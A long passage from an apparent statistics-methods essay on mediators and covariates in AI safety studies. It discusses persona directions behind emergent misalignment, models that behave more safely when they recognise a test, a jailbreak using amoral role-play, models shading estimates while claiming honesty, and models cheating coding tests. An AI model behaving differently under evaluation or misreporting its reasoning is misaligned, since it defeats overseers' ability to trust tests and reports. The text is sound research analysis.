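| Bad advice | None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Bad advice | Persona removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Bad advice | Random directions removed from activations | 27.5% | 0.894 |
| Benign | Persona removed from activations | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| Bad advice, fewer matrices trained | None | 26.7% | 0.801 |
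| Bad advice, fewer matrices trained | Persona removed from weight updates | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Bad advice, fewer matrices trained | Only the persona part of updates kept | 11.5% | 0.507 |

The first three rows each rest on 2,100 answers from three training runs. The rate with the persona removed was zero on every question and at every checkpoint, and it stayed near zero (0.024 percent) when Nadaf trained for twice as long. One worry was that the persona directions overlap with a direction associated with the model's normal assistant character. Removing only the part that doesn't overlap still gave a rate of zero.

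The random control rules out that deleting any few directions at these layers would prevent misalignment. But four random directions out of 5,120 contain on average less than 0.1 percent of the squared length of the activations, and the persona directions contain much more. Deleting any four directions that contain a large share might therefore also prevent misalignment, as Nadaf acknowledges. The control also uses only one random draw of directions, repeated over three training runs.

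The weight filter's failure is weak evidence against the persona hypothesis because the filter doesn't hold the persona fixed. It stops the new weight changes from writing directly along the persona directions, but the original weights can still write there when their inputs change, so training could shift the persona indirectly. Unless a researcher checks that M stayed in place, a null result like this is little evidence about mediation.

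### A controlled direct effect at zero

With the persona held at zero during training, bad advice and benign data both lead to a misalignment rate of 0.0 percent, so the controlled direct effect of the data is zero. If ordinary benign training also leaves the rate near zero, as seems likely, the total effect of bad advice is about 28 percentage points, and holding the persona at zero prevents all of it.

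The projection removes the model's ordinary persona activity along with any shift caused by the bad advice. Because that ordinary activity is not zero, the result is not the natural direct effect. Nadaf had planned to make injection the main experiment if the untouched model barely used the persona directions, but a preliminary check showed that it used them enough to keep the original plan.

Suppose that harmful data would raise misalignment by 8 points if the persona stayed at its ordinary level, but would have no effect if the persona were held at zero, because the data needs some persona activity to act on. The controlled direct effect at zero would be 0 and the natural direct effect would be 8, so the persona shift would mediate 20 of the 28 points. Nadaf's experiment cannot distinguish this case from one in which the shift mediates all 28.

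Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the experiment holds persona activity fixed while it can shape the weights during training, but lets it vary when the model answers. Deleting the persona only when the model answers removed 36 percent of the misalignment. Nadaf suggests that the finished model may also express its misalignment by other routes, or that deletion may be less effective at that stage. We therefore can't conclude that a finished model's bad answers all pass through its persona activity at the time it answers.

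### Whether the model still received the treatment

To test whether a drug works by lowering blood pressure, researchers could use a second drug to hold blood pressure constant. But if the second drug also stops the stomach from absorbing the first, patients won't improve, whether or not the first drug works by lowering blood pressure. The projection may have caused a similar problem. The model trained without the persona never gave bad advice on its training topic, so it may have failed to learn from the data.

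The measure of narrow adherence cannot settle this, because Nadaf computed it from the same alignment scores as the main outcome, with a different cut-off and only on answers close to the training topic. Anything that makes all answers more aligned will lower adherence to bad advice and raise adherence to benign data. The perfect score in the benign row therefore doesn't show that the projection leaves learning intact.

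It is also possible that giving reckless financial advice is itself part of the persona. In that case, no intervention could remove the persona and keep the narrow behavior, and the hypothesis would predict the collapse. Or the projection may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf found some support for this second possibility in a different experiment, which restricted how training could change the weights. The restriction reduced a measure of broad misalignment, but it also reduced the model's tendency to portray a harmful author on request from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale. With a random restriction, it was 9.56. Nadaf did not run this test on the models trained with the projection.

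A model could also learn to give bad advice while the projection removes its persona activity, then stop when researchers switch the projection off for testing and that activity returns at its ordinary, cautious level. Testing the same model with the projection on and off would show whether this happened.

### Partial reductions and a reversal

Drake and Eberstadt also deleted a persona direction throughout a rank-32 LoRA training run on insecure code. Afterward, 1.6 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.75 percent after ordinary training and 4.4 percent when they deleted a random direction. They repeated the experiment with two more seeds. Across the three runs, 0.8 to 2.0 percent of coherent prose answers were misaligned when they deleted the persona direction, compared with 5.1 to 10.0 percent when they deleted a random one.

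The remaining misalignment could be a direct effect of the data, or some of it might have come through the rest of the persona, because Drake and Eberstadt deleted only one direction per layer. A partly blocked mediator causes the same ambiguity as one measured with error.

Their check on the treatment is better than Nadaf's because they could judge whether code was insecure separately from whether other answers were misaligned. After training with the persona direction deleted, 8.0 percent of the model's coherent code was insecure, compared with 10.4 percent when a random direction was deleted. They conclude that the model retained the narrow skill of writing insecure code. However, the figure in the same chart for the model trained without any deletion is 27.8 percent. If these figures are comparable, deleting either direction kept the model from learning much of what it otherwise would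 have, but deleting the persona direction had only a slightly larger effect than deleting the random one. It is therefore hard to attribute the fall in misalignment relative to the random control to a failure to learn.

A different intervention had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the persona, then tested them without steering. In the first run with a 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from 24.0 to 51.2 percent.

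| Model | No steering | Steered away from persona | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The figures are averages over three runs, except for the range in the top row. The rise occurred in every run at both sizes.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the model compensates for the steering. Suppose the model fits the medical advice best with a persona reading of 3. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to supply 3. If researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to supply 7 to reach the same total, and when the steering stops, the reading is 7. Projection returns the reading to zero whatever the weights supply, so training creates no pressure for them to supply more. The same arithmetic explains why Chen and colleagues could prevent a trait by adding its vector during training,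 since the weights don't need to supply anything if researchers already add 3.

This explanation predicts that models steered away from the persona during training will have unusually high persona readings once the steering stops. Researchers can check this directly. If the explanation is right, steering away from the persona during training raises M in the finished model, and anyone who assumed that it lowered M would conclude that the persona protects against misalignment.

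Nadaf disagrees with Drake and Eberstadt about why projection and steering gave opposite results. Drake and Eberstadt emphasize the training data, and think the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code, where no example states a harmful intent, but one part of a broader change when the examples are openly harmful. If so, removing the persona would help with insecure code but could backfire with openly harmful examples. Nadaf thinks the results differ because projection and steering are different operations, and points out that misalignment also fell when Drake and Eberstadt used projection on a model fully fine-tuned on medical advice. But Drake and Eberstadt applied that projection to the finished model, not during training.

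Nadaf's own results are a better argument. Projection during training brought misalignment to zero in runs on risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice, even though both are openly harmful. However, these runs used LoRA, while the steering runs trained all the weights. Projecting the persona out during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would help separate the two explanations, but neither paper reports this experiment.

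### Controls for a convincing design

A study that combined the strengths of these experiments would need the following controls.

- Researchers should fix the persona directions before fine-tuning and derive them from material other than the test questions. Nadaf did this, and it prevents M from being a second measurement of Y.
- They should train on both harmful and sound data, each with and without the intervention, using several seeds for every combination. All four groups are necessary to compare the total effect with the controlled direct effect.
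- The random control should use several sets of directions that carry as much of the activations as the persona does. Directions for writing style would be a useful addition, since Nadaf extracted some by the same method.
- A measure of narrow learning should not depend on the alignment score. Researchers could use the loss on unseen training examples, or a security check for code. They should also test whether the model can still write a villain when asked.
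- They should record the persona reading during training and again after lifting the intervention, to confirm that the intervention held M where they intended. Testing the model with the intervention still on would reveal whether switching it off changes the answers.
- At least one group should have a realistic persona value instead of zero. At each training step, a second copy trained on sound data could read the same harmful example, and researchers could insert its persona activations into the first copy. This would come much closer to the natural direct effect.

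## Written reasoning as a mediator: the case of evaluation awareness

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. When researchers send such a model a dangerous request to see whether it refuses, the model sometimes writes in its reasoning that the user may be testing it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and a written remark like this is verbalized evaluation awareness, or a "test statement" for short. Evaluation awareness worries developers because a model that refuses only when it recognizes a test may comply when real users make the same request.

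Training changes how often models write test statements. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured this in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. Test statements were about equally common after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but substantially more common after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found at least weak signs of evaluation awareness in 0.9 percent of answers from the larger OLMo 3 base model and 6.1 percent of those from the final reasoning model.

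Suppose the final model also refuses more harmful requests, and an analyst wants to know whether the last training stage made it safer. To exclude the influence of test awareness, the analyst controls for statements about being tested, perhaps by comparing only answers without one. But training may have caused those statements. If they in turn cause refusals, they are a mediator, and controlling for them removes part of the effect under study. The same problem arises if the treatment is a cue in the prompt, such as a line announcing a test.

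An evaluator might want to remove that part, because ordinary users aren't running tests. The adjusted figure does this only if the written statement captures the full effect of recognizing a test on the answer.

### Recognition without a statement

A model might recognize a test without writing anything about it. If X is the training or the cue, U the unspoken recognition, S the test statement and Y refusal, the causal graph is

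X → U → S → Y, with additional arrows U → Y and X → Y

Recognition mediates the effect of X. It also causes both the statement and the refusal, so it confounds the effect of S on Y.

In an invented example, model A recognizes a test in 20 percent of its answers, and model B, which has had more training, does so in 60 percent. Both models refuse 80 percent of the time when they recognize a test and 40 percent of the time otherwise. They write that they are being tested in half of the answers where they recognize a test, and never in the others. Writing this has no effect on whether they refuse.

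| | Refusals, model A | Refusals, model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 48.0% | 64.0% | 16.0 |
| Answers with a test statement | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| Answers without one | 44.4% | 57.1% | 12.7 |

With equal numbers of answers from each model, a fifth of all answers contain a statement, so the adjusted gap is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 12.7 = 10.2 points. The analyst would conclude that test statements cause more than a third of the effect, when they cause none of it. The effect that bypasses recognition is zero, not 10.2 points. The statement is a noisy measure of recognition, like the persona reading in the section on mediators, so adjusting for it removes only part of recognition's effect.

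### Splitting, inserting and removing

To test whether the statement itself affects the answer, researchers have to edit the reasoning. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, moral dilemmas, political opinions and scenarios in which a misaligned choice would help the model reach a goal. In each of their three designs, they compared answers to the same prompt.

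| Design | Comparison | Largest pooled shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Runs that naturally contain a test statement and runs that don't | 3.7 points (ω up to 0.31) |
| Inserting | Reasoning with an added test statement and reasoning with an added neutral sentence | A third of the way in: ω up to 0.06. At the start: 11.3 points on political opinions (ω = 0.27) |
| Removing | Reasoning rewritten from just after the statement and reasoning rewritten from just before it, without a new one | ω up to 0.12 |

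Cohen's omega (ω) measures how far apart two distributions of answers are. The usual formula is

ω = √( Σ (p₁ − p₀)² / p₀ )

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of each kind of answer in the two groups. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. The division by p₀ gives rare answers a lot of weight. If one kind of answer grows from 1 to 4 percent, ω is already about 0.30, so a shift of only a few points can count as a medium effect.

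Knecht and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and split the runs by whether the reasoning contained a test statement. This split estimates an association, since the researchers didn't change anything. Comparing runs of the same prompt rules out the prompt as a confounder, but recognition could still vary between runs and affect both the statement and the answer. If recognition and the statement push answers in the same direction, the split overstates the statement's effect, so the small shifts are stronger evidence that the statement has little effect. However, the researchers reduced each group of runs to its most common answer. If a model refused in 60 percent of runs without a statement and 90 percent of runs with one, the most common answer in both groups would be a refusal, so the shift would be zero.

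Inserting a mention of a test into reasoning that would not have contained one gives an estimate of its effect. Any inserted sentence might disrupt the reasoning, so the control runs had a sentence of general self-reflection in the same place. Comparing the two sets of runs isolates the effect of mentioning a test.

Removing test statements estimates the effect of those that arose naturally. The researchers cut the reasoning just before the first test statement and had the model continue, with up to 20 attempts, until it produced a version without one. Rewriting can itself change an answer, so in the control runs they cut just after the statement and let the model continue. Models often wrote a new test statement after the cut, and many runs reached the 20-attempt limit. The results therefore describe only reasoning that the model could complete without a test statement, which is a form of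 selection by filtering.

Inserting or removing statements, like steering, leaves X unchanged, so it estimates only the effect of S on Y. The indirect effect of training through the statement also depends on how much training changes how often such statements appear.

The timing of the statement also matters. A statement at the very start moved political answers toward taking no position by 11.3 points, while the same kind of statement a third of the way in had almost no effect (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, a late statement may result from the decision to refuse, and controlling for it would be more like controlling for a second measurement of the outcome than for a mediator.

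The effects also differed between models, which the pooled figures don't show. An inserted statement moved GPT-OSS-120b toward left-leaning political answers by 26.1 points, while other models that changed moved toward taking no position. On the safety benchmark, most of the effect came from Qwen3-32B.

### Studies that find larger effects

In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect on safety. They gave 17 models 313 harmful requests inside a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) that asked the model to play an amoral character. They then began the model's reasoning with "The user seems to be evaluating my safety and testing my boundaries here" and the unfinished sentence "So I should". The share of safe answers rose by 33 percentage points on average. In QwQ-32B it rose from 9 percent to at least 96 percent, but in DeepSeek-R1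 only from 1 to 8 percent.

Several differences could explain the gap between this result and the near-zero effects above. Fan and colleagues put their text at the start, where Knecht and colleagues also found their largest effect. Their wording names safety as the subject of the test, and "So I should" prompts the model to draw a conclusion from it. They compared the edited runs with ordinary runs, not with runs that began with a neutral sentence, so interrupting the role-play may account for some of the 33 points. Under the jailbreak, most models also gave many unsafe answers that the added text could prevent. Knecht and colleagues used no jailbreaks, and their models rarely gave unsafe answers.

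Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. For each of 52 harmful prompts, they took one piece of reasoning by Qwen3-32B that did not mention a test, cut it at a random sentence and added a short remark about a test. They sampled 50 continuations for each wording. The model refused 48.8 percent of the time after a remark that the user might be testing its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7 percent of the time after a remark that the user might be testing its ability to refuse. Both versions interrupt the reasoning at the same place, so the 21.9-point difference must come from the wording.

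Written text can therefore change refusals in Qwen3-32B, the model that also drove the safety result of Knecht and colleagues. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also reports effects in the same direction on covert harmful behavior, which increased when evaluation awareness was removed and decreased when it was injected. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model, the benchmark and the position of the text, so an estimate from one model is a poor guide to how much of an effect adjustment would remove in another.

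### When cue, statement and behavior come apart

Fan and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Some versions included a history of five earlier queries, either everyday questions or queries from the safety test. The table compares the two histories for three models. For Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B, the prompt also included a false statement that no evaluation was taking place.

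| Model | Earlier queries | Answers with a test statement | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Everyday | 0% | 6% |
| Mistral Large | Safety test | 6% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Everyday | 9% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Safety test | 5% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Everyday | 59% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Safety test | 92% | 7% |

In Mistral Large, the test queries raised the share of safe answers by 66 percentage points, but the share of responses stating that the model was being tested rose by only 6. In Qwen2.5-72B, safe answers became more common while such statements became rarer. Most of the cue's effect on these models' answers therefore did not depend on such statements. The models may have recognized the test without saying so, but the cue could also have acted directly, since a history full of harmful requests is a reason for caution whether or not they come from a tester.

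DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern. It wrote a test statement in 92 percent of answers but gave safe answers only 7 percent of the time. When it recognized the test in its reasoning and leaned toward refusing, 94.4 percent of its answers were still unsafe. An analyst who counted test statements would overestimate the cue's effect on DeepSeek-R1's behavior and underestimate its effect on Mistral Large's.

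Written reasoning can also be wrong about what influences an answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version of the prompt, the user mentioned a bet and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In the other version, an estimate below the threshold led to the good donation. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. Claude models often revised their estimate until it fell on the side that helped the good cause, while writing that they were giving an honest figure.

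If an analyst coded each piece of reasoning for whether it admitted to favoring the good cause, then controlled for that covariate, most of the bias would remain, because the covariate would be "no" for many of the answers the bet had influenced. Comparing answers to the two versions of the prompt gives the total effect without relying on the model's account of itself. Researchers can estimate the effect of a test cue in the same way, by adding or removing one line of the prompt and not controlling for the reasoning.

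### A model trained to behave differently under test

For most models, nobody knows in advance how recognizing a test should change behavior, so some researchers train a model to react in a known way. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* introduced a model that adds type hints to its Python code when it believes it is being evaluated, but not when it believes it is working for real users. Type hints, which are labels that specify what kind of data a piece of code expects, are harmless and easy to count. The model learned to add them partly from documents that described it as doing so.

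Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models of this kind based on Nemotron and Qwen3.5. They resampled parts of the reasoning until their detector found no test statements, then compared the use of type hints in evaluation-like and deployment-like contexts. The remaining gap was 7.0 points in the Nemotron model and 65.3 points in the Qwen model.

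These gaps estimate the controlled direct effect of the context with the statement held at "none". Calculating the share of the effect that runs through the statements also requires the gap without suppression. If that gap was 8 points in the Nemotron model, almost none of the effect ran through the statements, and if it was 40 points, most of it did.

Even without unspoken recognition, the remaining gap could exist because training might have taught the model to add type hints in response to certain phrases in the prompt. To look for recognition, Montoya and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell evaluation from deployment on tasks without any coding. They then applied the probes to coding answers with the statements suppressed. Given one answer from each context, the probe would rank the pair correctly 81 percent of the time for Nemotron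 and 71 percent for Qwen, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models therefore still represented the difference between the contexts, but this doesn't prove that they used it to decide whether to add type hints.

### Measuring what the model does not write

An analyst could try controlling for a probe's reading instead of the written statement, though Heidari and colleagues found little agreement between the two. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In all six models they studied, the probe at the best layer separated test questions from ordinary conversations clearly better than chance. But the correlation between the probe's reading and how strongly each answer suggested evaluation awareness did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer.

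The correlation may be weak partly because the data varied so little. All the prompts in this comparison came from one honesty benchmark, so every case was a test, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The correlation could be higher across a mix of tests and ordinary conversations. Steering toward the evaluation side of the probe's direction increased statements about being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes, even though the model's position along it without steering hardly predicts what it writes.

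Since neither measure clearly tracks recognition, a model in which researchers know when recognition occurs would help. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to put a meaningless marker in its response whenever it believes it is being evaluated, without mentioning the evaluation in words. Researchers can use the marker as a label to test probes. A probe that works on this model might still miss recognition in models that didn't learn to signal it.

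### Splitting a fall in refusals three ways

Feng and colleagues tried to measure the separate pathways by changing the network directly. They looked for the neurons (single entries in the activations inside an MLP block) whose activation in test statements differed most from their activation in the rest of the same reasoning, then fixed those neurons at their average value outside test statements. Before this change, 12.6 to 51.8 percent of answers had a test statement, depending on the model and benchmark. With 5,000 neurons fixed, at most 1.4 percent did.

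In QwQ-32B, refusals fell too. To check whether the missing test statements were responsible, Feng and colleagues selected questions on which the model wrote no such statement with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 percent. There was no statement to remove, so most of this fall must have come from changes inside the network.

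The same neurons might affect refusal directly, without any connection to tests. To isolate their contribution along the model's refusal direction, Feng and colleagues compared the original intervention with a version that preserved it. They then split the rest of the fall in refusal by whether the original answer contained a test statement.

| Part of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Contribution along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
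| Other changes, in answers that originally had no test statement | 39–47% |
| Other changes, in answers that originally had one | 4–10%, not clearly different from zero |

Roughly half of the fall came from a direct effect on refusal. Studies that steer a model away from evaluation awareness may therefore be wrong to attribute any change in behavior to the model no longer recognizing a test, because the steering direction may overlap with refusal in the same way.

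Feng and colleagues treat the last two rows as upper limits on the effects of unspoken recognition and of the written statement. This assumes that the effects combined in each row don't work against each other. The small share for the statement also reflects how rarely models write one. If a tenth of answers contain a statement and removing it lowers the refusal rate by 20 points in those answers, the overall rate falls by only 2 points. Feng and colleagues also measured the contribution along the refusal direction with all the other changes in place. If the pathways interact, measuring that contribution on its own could give a different share, just as noising and denoising can give different results.

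### Two mediators in one covariate

An analyst who records only whether a model wrote that it was being tested may be combining statements with different effects. Zhuang and Aranguri collected 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. They sorted the statements about testing by whether they described a test of the model's capabilities, such as following instructions, or of its safety, such as whether it would refuse.

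| What the statement refers to | Share of answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| Not specified | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Answers with either kind of statement are refusals more often than answers with no statement. Zhuang and Aranguri describe the two kinds as having opposite relationships with refusal, but that is true only relative to a general remark about testing. When they inserted "the user might be testing me", the model refused 58.7 percent of the time, between the rates for the remarks about complex instructions and about refusing.

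Even so, combining the two kinds of statement can mislead. Suppose two models write test statements equally often and refuse at the rates in the table for each kind. Three quarters of the first model's statements are about capabilities and the rest are about safety, while the second model has the reverse proportions. Among answers with a statement, the first model refuses 51.9 percent of the time and the second 70.5 percent. An analyst who controlled for the presence of a statement would find this 18.6-point gap and might call it a direct effect of training, although it comes entirely from the mix of statements.

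Interventions can change this mix. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B toward evaluation awareness, the share of statements about safety alone fell from 43.9 to 19.4 percent, and the share about capabilities alone rose from 28.9 to 57.0 percent.

Recording the two kinds as separate covariates would remove the false gap in the example, but it would not make either coefficient causal. Zhuang and Aranguri also cut the reasoning just before a natural test statement and let the model continue. In about two thirds of the continuations, the model wrote another statement of the same kind, more than half of the time in the next sentence. The prompt and the earlier reasoning seem to determine which kind of statement appears, and could also determine whether the model refuses.

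## Choosing covariates when their causal role is disputed

A written test statement comes after the prompt and before the answer. General capability, a common covariate when comparing models, is harder to place in time. Analysts usually measure it as benchmark accuracy, and the same score may reflect a cause of the treatment, a result of the treatment or a result of the outcome.

### Three graphs for one benchmark score

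Suppose an analyst compares 60 released models to find out whether reinforcement learning on coding tasks (X) makes models cheat more often (Y), for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The analyst considers controlling for each model's score on a coding benchmark (C).

| Graph | How it could arise | What controlling for C does |
|---|---|---|
| C → X, C → Y, X → Y | Developers mostly give this training to models that are already capable, and capable models find more ways to cheat | Removes a false part of the association |
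| X → C → Y, X → Y | The training makes models more capable, and capable models find more ways to cheat | Removes the part of the real effect that passes through capability |
| X → Y → C | The benchmark uses the same tasks, so successful cheating raises the score | Removes part of the real effect, because C is partly a measurement of Y |

In the third graph, let Y = 0.5X + noise and C = Y + noise, with X assigned at random and both noise terms having variance 1. The slope of Y on X is 0.5, but falls to 0.25 when the analyst controls for C.

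All three graphs can be partly right at once. As with the persona, the remedy is to measure the starting model, here on tasks unrelated to the outcome. For a closed model, researchers usually have only the final score, so they can't tell from the data how much of the adjustment removes bias and how much adds it.

### Judges that favor similar models

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether these judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 fields, and had each model answer them twice, once by choosing among listed options and once in free text. From the multiple-choice answers they computed the similarity between each model and each of nine judges:

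similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. The outcome was the share of a model's free-text answers that the judge marked correct without seeing the answer key.

Similarity and score had an average correlation of 0.84. Capability explains some of this, because capable models give more correct answers and may also resemble capable judges more. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as accuracy rises, even after correcting for chance. They therefore controlled for multiple-choice accuracy. The partial correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for each. With only 38 or 39 models per judge, the estimates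 are imprecise, and the lowest has a 95 percent interval of 0.03 to 0.60.

Accuracy could be a mediator as well as a confounder. For example, a model trained on the judge's answers might become both more similar to the judge and more accurate. Controlling for correctness makes sense in either role, because the question is whether judges favor similar models beyond what those models' answers deserve, which is a direct effect. As usual, this assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both correctness and score.

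The weaker point is the covariate, which measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions even though the judges scored free-text answers. Instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families did better in free text than their multiple-choice results would suggest, and five of the nine judges come from these families. If models also resemble judges from their own family, part of the remaining correlation could reflect better answers instead of favoritism. A panel of five models with access to the answer key also graded the free-text answers, and its verdicts would be a better covariate. A more direct test would compare pairs of wrong answers to the same question and check whether the judge more often accepts the one from the model more similar to it.

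Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improves more when the two models make different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models. Both the improvement and the gap are calculated partly from the strong model's starting accuracy, so it is hard to say how much of the drop is a correction for confounding. Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to another without harming its capabilities, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

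### The mathematical form of the control

Even when everyone agrees that capability is a confounder, the result can depend on how the analyst adjusts for it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether how differently two models write predicts how often they choose the same wrong answer on a benchmark, corrected for chance. Shared wrong answers matter to anyone who uses one model to catch another's mistakes. To measure how differently two models write, they compressed pairs of responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much structure the responses shared, after removing what length and character frequency would explain.

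The study compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks. The capability controls are the average accuracy of the two models and the difference between their accuracies. The table gives average rank correlations, which are negative if pairs that write more differently share fewer wrong answers.

| Controls | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.269 | −0.318 to −0.220 |
| Average accuracy and gap, linear | −0.077 | −0.188 to 0.034 |
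| The same, with squares and their product | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 |
| The same, as ranks | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |
| Ranks, plus difference in meaning | −0.216 | −0.309 to −0.122 |

The next two rows suggest that the association remains once capability is controlled, though an analyst who tried only the linear version might report that it disappears. Capability has a curved relationship with both variables, so a linear control removes only part of its influence. After the linear adjustment, the squares and product still explained about 30 percent of the remaining variation in the ranked outcome. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the leftover influence of capability pushed the two variables in the same direction, which hid part of the negative association.

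In an extreme case, a linear control removes none of the confounding. Let C have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X and Y each equal C² plus separate noise with variance 2. X and Y correlate at 0.5 only because of C. But C is uncorrelated with C², so the partial correlation given C is still 0.5. Adding C² as a covariate reduces it to zero.

Analysts should choose a covariate's functional form before seeing the results, and report the alternatives too. Ranks handle curved relationships that only rise or only fall, while squared terms or separate categories can handle ones that rise and then fall. In this study the quadratic and rank versions agree closely, which is a good reason to trust them over the linear one.

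None of these forms fixes the other problem, which is that capability is calculated from the same benchmark answers as the outcome. Tieman and Markou partly address this in two ways. First, they subtracted each model's typical value from both the predictor and the outcome, which removes a pair's average accuracy from the analysis. The association was then somewhat stronger, at −0.257 after the remaining controls. Second, when they tested groups of five models, they matched the groups on capability using half of the questions and scored them on the other half. When the models voted, groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for matched groups.

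The matched groups may still differ in ways that nobody measured, so this isn't proof that diversity itself prevents shared errors.

### Good, bad and neutral controls

Cinelli and colleagues classify covariates with a series of small causal graphs. The summary below groups their categories by how the covariate relates to the treatment and outcome. The verdicts are for the total effect.

| Covariate | Verdict | Result of adding it |
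|---|---|---|
| Lies on an open back-door path and blocks it | Good | Removes confounding |
| Affects only the outcome | Neutral | Usually makes the estimate more precise |
| Affects only the treatment | Neutral at best | Makes the estimate less precise and magnifies any remaining confounding |
| Is an effect of the treatment that leads nowhere else | Neutral | Usually makes the estimate less precise |
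| Is a mediator, or an effect of one | Bad | Removes part of the effect |
| Is a collider on a path that is otherwise closed | Bad | Creates a false association |
| Is an effect of the outcome | Bad | Distorts the effect |

The third row surprises many people, because the covariate comes before the treatment and strongly predicts it. Suppose a discount (Z) leads some developers to buy a harmful dataset, and careless developers (U) are also more likely to buy it. Carelessness makes the finished models worse, but the dataset itself does nothing:

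X = Z + U + noise
Y = U + noise

If every variable on the right-hand side has variance 1, the slope of Y on X is 1/3, all of it spurious. Controlling for the discount raises the slope to 1/2 because it removes a harmless source of variation in X, so carelessness accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

Some verdicts change if the question is about a direct effect. We also can't use the taxonomy to determine which row a covariate belongs in, and capability could belong in several.

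### When nobody knows the true graph

Running every plausible regression and reporting the whole range of estimates, which is called a multiverse analysis, doesn't avoid causal assumptions. Some researchers do this in response to the common objection that nobody knows the true causal graph, so a method that starts from one is useless in practice. With ten optional covariates, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible regressions. A multiverse analysis mixes regressions that control for confounders with others that control for mediators and colliders, and treats them all as estimates of the same effect.

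Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, accepts the objection and proposes that researchers draw a small set of candidate graphs that differ only in the disputed arrows. For each graph, they list the sets of covariates that would give the total effect if that graph were true, and report the estimates separately. By comparing the estimates across graphs, readers can see whether the dispute matters for this question and, if it does, which arrow is responsible.

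The pooled range can hide how much the estimate depends on the causal graph. Okubo simulated data with a true effect of 0.5 and five covariates, one of each main type, and ran a regression for each of the 32 possible subsets of covariates. Every estimate was positive and 98.7 percent were statistically significant, so the finding looked robust. But the average estimates under four candidate graphs were 0.50, 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09. The estimates within each graph were close together and did not indicate which graph was true.

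Letting software choose the covariates doesn't help. Okubo tried a popular method that keeps whichever variables best predict the treatment or the outcome. The method kept the mediator every time, because mediators predict outcomes well, and its estimates were too low by 0.42 on average.

The candidate graphs can come from published disputes, from the order of events, or from a colleague who doubts the finding and draws the graph under which it fails. Researchers should include the least favorable graph that someone could reasonably defend. They should also give a reason for each disputed arrow and say whether it is established or only a hypothesis.

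Okubo's example of union wages closely resembles the capability problem. Workers' occupations may affect whether they get a union job, or having a union job may affect their occupation. In a sample of 595 American household heads from 1982, union coverage raises pay by about 10.8 percent if occupation and industry are confounders and 7.4 percent if they are mediators. The effect is positive and significant either way, so only its size is in dispute. But if occupation before joining is a confounder and occupation afterwards is a mediator, no set of covariates in the 1982 data gives the right answer, and the analyst would need to know each worker's earlier occupation.

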